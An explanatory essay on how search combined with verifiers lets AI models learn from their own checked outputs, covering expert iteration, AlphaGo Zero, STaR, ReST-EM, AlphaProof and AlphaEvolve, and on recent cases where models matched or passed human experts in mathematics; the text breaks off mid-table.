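*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a player of a given rating would make. The study used positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers reading the network's internal activity detected chess features, such as a threatened piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, with a separate copy for each type of feature. At the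 lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

Maia-2 already represented much of what it needed to find the better move when it predicted the blunder, which supports the comparison with the actress. But Maia-2 also learned from strong players' games, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained only to predict weak players' moves would learn things those players don't know. Each retrained layer helped mainly with its own type of position, so the retraining didn't produce a generally stronger player.

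*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that human labels limited a language model's accuracy at guessing the gender of a blog's author. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% of the time on the examples they labelled for the model. A method that used no human labels raised the pretrained model's accuracy to 80%, the same as training on the true answers. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels gave lower accuracy, as did using a commercially fine-tuned model.

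The method worked because the pretrained model could already draw the distinction the task required. It failed when the experimenters invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. Even if a model has more knowledge than its annotators, it still needs some signal of which answers count as good.

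## How does search make training data better than the model's usual output?

Search combined with a verifier can produce training data that is better than the model's usual output, because the model trains only on those of its answers that pass the check. Expert iteration repeats this process with each improved model. Researchers first developed expert iteration for board games, where the rules determine who has won.

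### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their system has two parts. A neural network, the apprentice, picks a move immediately. A tree search, the expert, is much slower but plays better because it explores what could happen next. Each round has four steps:

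1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves come out best.
3. Training makes a new apprentice imitate the expert's results.
4. The new apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

Step 3 is imitation, as in SFT. Human demonstrations have no equivalent of step 4, because the people who wrote them don't improve when the model does.

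The expert in Hex is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations and spends more of them on moves that have done well. At each position it chooses the move with the highest value of

r/n + c · √(ln N / n) + w · p/(n + 1).

Here N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and r is the total of their results. The middle term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The last term is a bonus based on p, the probability that the apprentice gives the move. Anthony and colleagues set w to 100, so a move with p = 0.3 gets a bonus of 30 before its first simulation, 0.3 after 99 simulations and 0.01 after 2,999. The apprentice therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but after enough simulations the results outweigh its influence, so the search can find better moves than the apprentice would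 choose alone.

Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to copy a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without any search, the network roughly matched the plain search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide the search, and the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the 10,000-simulation version.

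In each round, the apprentice can be at most as strong as the expert. Suppose search always adds 200 rating points to the network that guides it, and imitation loses 50 of them. The apprentice then gains 150 points per round as long as the expert keeps improving, but only 150 points in total if the expert stays fixed. Real gains shrink over time, but later apprentices in the Hex experiments comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

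The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues couldn't test it against newer versions of MoHex, which were stronger.

### AlphaGo Zero and human games

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go and published it in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random weights and the rules of the game but no human games. For each position, its network produces a probability for every move and a value that estimates who will win. A search then uses both, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search averages the network's value for that position into the scores of the moves that led there.

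The share of simulations that each move receives becomes the training target π. After the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π_a ln p_a + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search finds that the second leads to better positions and divides its simulations 300, 1,200 and 100. The targets are then 19%, 75% and 6%. The middle term of the loss starts at 1.13 and falls to 0.70 if the network learns to match the search exactly.

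The game result acts as the verifier. Without it, mistakes in v would cause errors in the search, and training would copy those errors back into the network. Silver and colleagues added another check: a new network could generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. If the two networks were equally strong, the new one would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

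DeepMind trained one version of AlphaGo Zero for three days and a larger one for 40 days. The larger version then played a tournament against DeepMind's earlier programs, in which each program had five seconds per move.

| Program | Rating | Trained on human games? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes, before self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes, before self-play |
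| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes, before self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | No |

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. In longer matches, the three-day version beat AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0, and the 40-day version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. At the end of training, search still added 2,130 points to the network's rating, so its moves were much better training targets than the network's own.

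To compare search with human data directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server. Imitation trains a network to predict people's moves, and this one predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero and 51.3% for the 40-day version. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their table shows it had the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

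This is strong evidence that a search loop can overtake imitation, though the KGS training games were played by amateurs, and a network trained on professional games might have played better. Starting from human games also doesn't have to hold a program back. AlphaGo Master began by imitating people, continued with the same kind of self-play, and won all 60 of its games against top professionals. Master lost to AlphaGo Zero, but that doesn't show how much the human data mattered, because Master also used input features designed by hand.

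### From game moves to written solutions

Sampling complete solutions from a language model and keeping the correct ones is a much cruder search than the one in Go, because it doesn't evaluate a solution until it is complete.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used search to produce written reasoning for questions that came with answers but no explanations. Starting from ten worked examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote one piece of reasoning per question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning and 73.0% for a model 30 times larger. This was a large improvement, but still well below the 89% that people score.

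A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that reasons properly on 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest will answer 68% correctly. About 12% of the reasoning that passes the check will then come from lucky guesses. The check also yields no training data for questions that the model never gets right. For those, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the answer, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and removed the answer from the prompt before training.

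Showing the model the correct answer makes it even easier for bad reasoning to pass. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Human Data*, this produced many more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) cites later experiments in which training on reasoning written with the answer in view made models worse at maths, even though every training example had passed the check. Filtering can also cause problems when the model produces its answers unaided. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR-style training often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

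### ReST-EM: filtering a model's own solutions

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a larger version of the loop, called ReST-EM, on PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. For APPS, a collection of programming problems, it wrote 64 solutions to each of 2,342 introductory problems. Each solution got a reward of 1 if it matched the known answer or passed the test cases, and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. The fine-tuned model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

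The fine-tuning step maximises

J(θ) = E_x E_{y∼p_old} [ r(x, y) · ln p_θ(y | x) ],

where p_old is the model that wrote the solutions and p_θ is the model in training. Since r is 1 or 0, this is ordinary SFT on the correct solutions. Suppose 10% of the model's attempts at the 7^2026 problem reach 649 by finding the 20-step cycle, 5% reach it by repeated squaring, and the rest are wrong. Among the correct solutions, two thirds use the cycle and one third use squaring. A model that copied them perfectly would raise its success rate on this question from 15% to 100%, without using a method it hadn't already found.

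A short calculation shows why the loop makes progress. For any positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1. Applying this with u = p_new/p_old gives

J(new) − J(old) = E_x Σ_y r · p_old · ln(p_new/p_old) ≤ E_x Σ_y r · (p_new − p_old).

The right-hand side is the change in the average success rate, so if training raises J by 0.05, that rate must rise by at least 5 percentage points. This holds only for the training questions, and it assumes that the researchers estimate J from unlimited samples and don't cap the number of solutions per problem.

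Researchers disagree about which model to train in each round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) divides related methods into those that restart from the original model and those that continue from the latest one. Singh and colleagues compared the two and found similar results on APPS, but better results from restarting on HumanEval, a programming test they hadn't used for training.

PaLM 2-L, the larger of their two main models, reached about 41% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To test whether repeating the rounds mattered, they also trained once on three times as many solutions from the original model, which gave 40.3%. Repeated rounds can help because an improved model solves problems that the original rarely solved. If the original succeeds on a problem 1% of the time, 32 attempts have a 27% chance of including a correct solution, and 96 attempts have a 62% chance. If one round of training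 raises the success rate to 5%, another 32 attempts have an 81% chance.

The 1.6-point difference is modest, and some of it could be noise. In a related experiment, accuracy fell slightly when the number of training questions rose from 2,000 to 4,000. Singh and colleagues said repeating the runs to measure such variation would be too expensive.

As in Go, training on the results of search transferred only part of the benefit of searching. The original PaLM 2-L scored 44.0% on MATH with a majority vote over 64 samples, more than the fine-tuned model's 41.9% on a single attempt. With the same vote, the fine-tuned model scored 48.8%. How much of the gain is new ability rather than greater reliability is a separate question.

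On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made results worse on both APPS and HumanEval, even though performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the APPS training set was about a third the size of the one for MATH. More sampling only adds solutions to existing problems, and Singh and colleagues note that people would have to collect new problems for each new kind of task.

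### The model's own solutions against human ones

ReST-EM normally trains on several solutions per problem, while human datasets usually have one. To compare the two fairly, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had produced at least one correct solution. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human-written solution to each question, and another on a randomly chosen correct model solution to each. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better on the test.

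The number of solutions can't explain this, because both copies had one per question. Human mistakes are also unlikely to explain it, because the human solutions were the benchmark's reference solutions. But the test left out the roughly 2,500 questions the model had never solved, where human solutions had the most to add.

One likely explanation is that a model gives its own solutions higher probability than human-written ones. In SFT, each training token raises that token's score in the network's last layer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.2 for a token with probability 0.8 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. Human-written solutions contain more low-probability words and steps, so training on them changes the model more, and much of that change may be to its style. Singh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

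Fine-tuning on unfamiliar solutions can make a model less accurate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3-4B, correctly answered 92.5% of questions on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its accuracy fell to 83.1% after fine-tuning on the human-written solutions that come with the dataset, but rose to 94.6% when it was fine-tuned on its own solutions instead.

*Third Eye* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, training copies of the same models on the same problems for the same number of steps, using either the models' own verified solutions or the reference solutions. Training on the reference solutions gave results 11.6 percentage points worse (uncertainty interval 8.6 to 14.5). But the reference solutions contained only 41–61% as many tokens per example as the models' own solutions, and the models trained on them wrote shorter answers. The share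 of programs with syntax errors rose from 1.7% to 18.6% for a Llama model and from 1.0% to 4.9% for a Qwen model. The paper doesn't conclude that correct reference solutions are inherently worse.

These experiments support using a model's own checked solutions, but they don't show that those solutions contain better reasoning than human solutions. A fairer comparison would use human solutions rewritten to match the model's usual length and style. When Du and colleagues asked language models to add reasoning steps to human solutions, the solutions became shorter on average, because the models also removed repetition. So matching length and style may take more than asking a model to keep the text and add steps.

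Training only on a model's own solutions has drawbacks too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic data tends to lack diversity and inherit errors, and describes human and machine data as complements. A verifier removes many of the errors, but it can't add methods missing from the model's solutions.

### Where the improvement comes from

There is a general objection to all this. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If Y carries information about X, and a program computes Z from Y alone, then

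I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. This is why Swamy and colleagues find it puzzling that RLHF usually works better than fitting the language model to people's comparisons directly.

With a verifier, part of the answer is that new information does come in from outside. The answer key for MATH isn't something the model computed. If the model can't tell which of its attempts are right, checking one with success probability p provides on average

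−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 0.47 bits for a success rate of 10% and 0.011 bits for a success rate of 0.1%, about forty times less. An answer key therefore contributes much less per attempt on problems that the model almost never solves.

AlphaGo Zero learned without an answer key. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so search adds no information to them in the theorem's sense. But the theorem ignores the computation needed to find that move. Similarly, the number 7387 determines its prime factors, 83 and 89, but finding them takes computation. Search does this kind of computation, and training stores some of the results in the network, where the next search can use them immediately.

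Search works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. Factoring 7,387 has such a gap, since multiplying 83 by 89 is enough to confirm the answer. Some checks are easy only because a person has already done the difficult part, such as solving a math problem to write the answer key. A proof checker doesn't need a known solution, only a precise statement of what to prove.

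Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap also explains the success of RLHF, where the system has to learn how to check. They trained small models to summarise texts, using the same human comparisons of summaries in two ways. The direct method raised the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one. For the indirect method, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, sampled 25 new summaries per text, and applied the same loss to the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries. The directly trained 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of these comparisons, or 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Adding the indirect method to the directly trained model raised its win rate to 59.3%, without any new human comparisons.

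One proposed explanation is that neural networks need less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones. Suppose there are 1,024 plausible rules for judging summaries, and each comparison eliminates half of those remaining. Ten comparisons are then enough to find the right rule. If there are 2^1000 plausible ways of writing summaries, finding the right one directly takes at least 1,000 comparisons. Once the reward model has learned the simpler judging rule, RL can use computation instead of more human data to find a way of writing that satisfies it.

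Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation on two tasks where writing a summary was little or no harder than judging one. In the first, summaries could be only two words long, which made writing one hardly more complicated than judging one, and the indirect method raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the score measured overlap with a hidden reference summary. Judging well required knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The indirect method didn't help here, with scores of 0.354 before and 0.352 after. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from small models on summarisation tasks. Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to falsify it, while their experiments counted against the five other explanations they considered.

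### Copying a fixed teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, and can improve the student quickly and substantially. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller PaLM 2-S on MATH solutions written by PaLM 2-L. This worked better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions, even with one solution per question and fewer questions. With several solutions per question, it also worked better than ReST-EM on the smaller model's own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions.

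But SFT has the same limit whether a person or a machine wrote the training data. A student that copies its teacher perfectly only reaches the teacher's average score. For example, the Hex network roughly matched the fixed search it had copied.

A verifier raises this limit somewhat. If a teacher solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, the verifier can keep only the correct solutions, and a student trained on those can become more reliable than the teacher on similar problems. This is search again, with the teacher making the attempts. Once developers have used the problems that the teacher can solve in a practical number of tries, further progress requires the student to make its own attempts, or a better teacher.

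## Where have models trained this way passed human experts?

Models trained on checked answers have passed human experts most clearly in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. It is harder to tell how much of that success comes from data the models found for themselves. The developers of a few systems have published what people supplied and what the model found, but the developers of the strongest current models have not. A record score from one of those models therefore doesn't show which data made it possible.

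### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies the expert-iteration loop behind AlphaGo Zero to mathematical proof. Its verifier is Lean, which computes what remains to be proved after each step. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n might include a step that separates the even values of n from the odd ones, leaving two simpler statements to prove. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof searches over possible steps until Lean confirms a complete proof or disproof. Because Lean checks every step, a lucky guess can't pass, as it could if the verifier checked only the final answer.

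People supplied the problems for AlphaProof's training. Human-written mathematics in formal languages is scarce, so DeepMind's developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problem statements from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the training set at 80 million problems. Even a wrong translation can be useful, because AlphaProof tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it. If the translator turns "the sum of two positive numbers is greater than either of them" into a statement about all numbers, the new statement is false, but a disproof using 1 and −1 is still sound training data. People also built Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems, and the developers say AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible without Mathlib's contributors.

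In July 2024, AlphaProof attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, which people had translated into Lean by hand. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The contestants worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and continued its training on them.

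Fifty-eight of the 609 contestants reached the gold-medal threshold, so about one in ten did better than the two systems together. AlphaProof's three solutions were worth 21 points, which is far above the average annotator's level but below that of the best young specialists, even though AlphaProof had extra time. The result shows that a model can get this far by learning from proofs it has found, but not how far the same model would have got by copying human proofs of the same problems.

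Later provers have done better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which adds tree search and informal reasoning to a fine-tuned proof model, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. AlphaProof Nexus, a later system related to AlphaProof, has solved several open Erdős problems without human help, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), although no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the solutions.

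### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, looks for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better programs and an evaluator scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

Liu (2026) observes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that systems of this kind work best when the goal is a number that a program can compute. Suppose the task is to place 11 points in a square so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Each program outputs a set of coordinates, and the evaluator computes the 55 distances between pairs and returns the smallest.

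The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and usually the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can be difficult. If the evaluator for the 11-point problem doesn't check that the points lie inside the square, the search will spread them further apart. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

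Some results go beyond the best that people had achieved, which is the fourth and highest meaning of human level. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). How impressive a record is, though, depends on how hard people had tried to beat the old one.

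AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop improves the programs but doesn't retrain the language model that writes them. So AlphaEvolve is good evidence that search with a verifier can beat the best human result, but it isn't evidence about training on what the search finds. Of the two systems, only AlphaProof tests the full argument.

### Records from models with undisclosed training

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 published how they trained it, but the companies behind the strongest current models have not released full details of their training. Those models' abilities may come from human-written text, RL with a verifier, people's preferences, the output of older models, or some mixture. Search while a model is being used can also produce a success that looks like the result of better training. For example, Liu describes a problem about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, wrote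 a wrong proof. Rethlas, a program that has GPT-5.5 write and check proofs in a loop, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu selected this example and presents Rethlas as one of his own group's systems.

At the 2025 olympiad, two models did better than AlphaProof's earlier silver medal. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. According to Liu, it wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limits, and former medallists graded them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, with official certification. Neither model needed people to translate the problems or a proof checker to confirm its steps. OpenAI also reported that its models had solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. The contest uses hidden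 tests to decide whether a program is correct, so it is close to the tasks that RLVR trains on.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's benchmark, contains research-level problems whose authors know the answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 evaluation problems (13%), and eight when given two attempts at each. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

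OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. A model that had learned all 28 and could solve nothing else would score 58%. Access therefore can't explain most of the gap between 58% and 97.6%, provided that the corrected set contains a similar share of problems OpenAI hasn't seen. A model that solves nearly every problem on a test covering so many specialities has probably passed any single mathematician, but confirming this would require comparing it with people working on the same problems. The test can't show whether the model has passed all mathematicians combined, because at least one person had already solved each problem.

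### Problems that nobody had solved

A problem that really is open has no published solution for a model to memorise. Liu mentions Erdős problem 397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof in early 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the olympiad.

First Proof was an attempt to avoid that problem. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results used in longer proofs) from their current research. Expert reviewers judged that about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions were correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. However, the mathematicians had already proved the lemmas themselves.

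Until July 2026, no one had proved or disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which claimed that polynomial maps meeting a certain condition never send two points to the same place. That month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample was hard to find but can be checked by calculating one determinant and substituting two points. Other researchers confirmed it within a day using Isabelle, a proof checker. Liu notes that experts care most about the two-dimensional version, which is still open.

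Single successes like this don't show how often a model fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides a better measure because it reports every attempt in a fixed run. GPT-6 Astra attempted each of the 68 conjectures once, within the $300 limit and 72 hours of working time, and solved two. The other four models in the run, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

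Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. These brought the total to five.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

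GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its score in the fixed run wasn't luck. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the cost limit would have ruled them out no matter how many attempts the model had. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

Most of the remaining conjectures had between two and five attempts, all unsuccessful. These are too few attempts to show that the conjectures are hard, in the sense of having a pass@k near zero. A model with a 20% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt would still fail three times in a row 51% of the time.

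The score may also understate what GPT-6 Astra can do, because the model had to write its proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. That proof was 18 pages long in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines long in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library. Few models could produce something of that length on a budget of $300.

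In August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from a version of Astra it had not yet released. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Epoch AI's figure was $44,000, but the two aren't comparable if OpenAI's leaves out problems on which the model failed. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the formal proofs. According to Liu, some researchers raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. A Lean proof can't settle this, because it shows only that an argument is valid.

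### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. Liu reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds roughly to one problem, the model produced full or partial results on about one in eleven. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's estimate that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro.

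About half of the results had not been fully verified when OpenAI published them. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one argument, which also invalidated a construction that the other two manuscripts used. OpenAI corrected or clarified another fourteen, bringing the total to 17 of 722, or 2.4%. The share with errors could be much higher, because this total includes only manuscripts that someone found reason to change within days. Liu lists eleven preprints in which OSVerify, an error-finding program from his own group, found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked.

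Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of the manuscripts close to his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of the thirty had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Relevance is a different standard from correctness, since a proof checker can confirm a theorem that no mathematician has any use for.

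Some of these manuscripts certainly go past the best human result, because they include Lean proofs of conjectures from Epoch AI's list. Mathematicians still have to check the claims in the unverified half. If a model can write proofs faster than people can read them, the work shifts from finding proofs to checking them, unless the model also supplies a formal version.

### The Riemann hypothesis

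The most important result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. He published the argument as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

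Nobody can read all 17 million lines of the proof, so confidence in it depends on the software that checks it. A bug in Lean's kernel, the small piece of code that does the checking, could let a false proof through. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The communities ran the proof through several of these versions.

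A proof kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend by it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion with an added external force, and critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the ordinary one. The risk of such a mismatch was much smaller for the Riemann hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Alpöge's theorem matched a definition already in Mathlib, so he hadn't written the statement to suit the proof.

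The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. The shorter version should make it easier for people to learn from the argument.

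Alpöge's announced proof of the Riemann Hypothesis goes beyond what human experts had achieved on one of the most heavily studied problems in mathematics, but he and Claude produced it together. He said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. His announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so the proof can't be connected to a particular way of training.

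Work on less famous problems also tends to be collaborative. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries up to the end of June 2026 in a public record of AI activity on Erdős problems. Human–AI collaborations outnumbered entries for AI working alone, as did uses of AI to formalise proofs or search the literature.

### Cases outside mathematics

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A persuasive conversation has no answer key, so this suggests that models can pass experts without an automatic check.

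Search with a verifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The systems may have combined the strengths of many persuasive writers in their pretraining data. RLHF may also help, since people may prefer answers they find convincing. Testing the same model before and after RLHF, against the same human experts, would help separate these explanations. Experimenters can measure persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation, or by counting how much they give. But every attempt takes a person's time, so this signal is much slower than a test suite.

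Research without a fixed goal has gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and researchers may judge a different approach to their own question harshly. Still, the difference between the engineering and the research is informative, because an agent can check whether its code runs but has no comparable test of whether an experiment answers the question.

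Operating a computer is a different sort of exception. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether models can complete tasks using ordinary software. When it launched in June 2026, the best model fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. An evaluator can often check the result automatically, such as whether a file has the right contents, so checking is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Errors accumulate when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, and doesn't notice or repair its mistakes, will finish only 22% of 50-step tasks.

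### One success or reliable success

An automatic check is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pass human experts. The results that went beyond anything people had achieved all needed only one success. A single valid proof settles a conjecture however many attempts failed before it, and a single better program sets a record. OpenAI's model could fail on thousands of problems, and Epoch AI could spend most of its $220,000 on failed attempts, because the verifier picked out the successes with almost no human time.

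People who ask a model to operate their computer need it to succeed on the first attempt, or at least to do no damage when it fails. Contests are more forgiving, but they still limit or penalize wrong answers. The ICPC lets teams resubmit after a wrong answer, with a penalty, while an olympiad contestant has to decide which proof to hand in. Models have passed the best human teams at the ICPC and reached gold-medal level in olympiads, so they can be reliable as well as occasionally brilliant, at least on problems that a strong student can solve in a few hours.

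Published results make passing the highest bar look easier than it is, because companies choose which successes to announce and successes in mathematics are unusually easy to confirm. In Epoch AI's fixed run, which best corrects for this, the strongest model solved 3% of the conjectures. Human choices were also part of many of the successes, from AlphaProof's million problem statements to Alpöge's choice of approach, though people no longer had to supply the answer in the cases with a formal proof.

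## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable?

A verifier can pick one correct proof out of thousands of failed attempts, but only if the model writes a correct one. If RL only raises the odds of answers that the base model (the model before RL) could already produce, the base model would set a limit on RL, though a higher one than copying people does. Search could bring a trained model up to this limit, but going further would take better pretraining, or solutions from a person or a stronger model. If RL can instead create abilities that the base model lacked, each round of training means the next search starts from a more capable model.

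### What each answer predicts

Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k for the same model before and after RL. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model solves each of the first 60 on 30% of its attempts, each of the next 20 on 1%, and the last 20 never. The table shows three invented outcomes of RL. In all three, the success rate on the first 60 problems rises to 80%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
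|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18% | 63% | 78% |
| After RL, if the 20 rarely solved problems rise to 10% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
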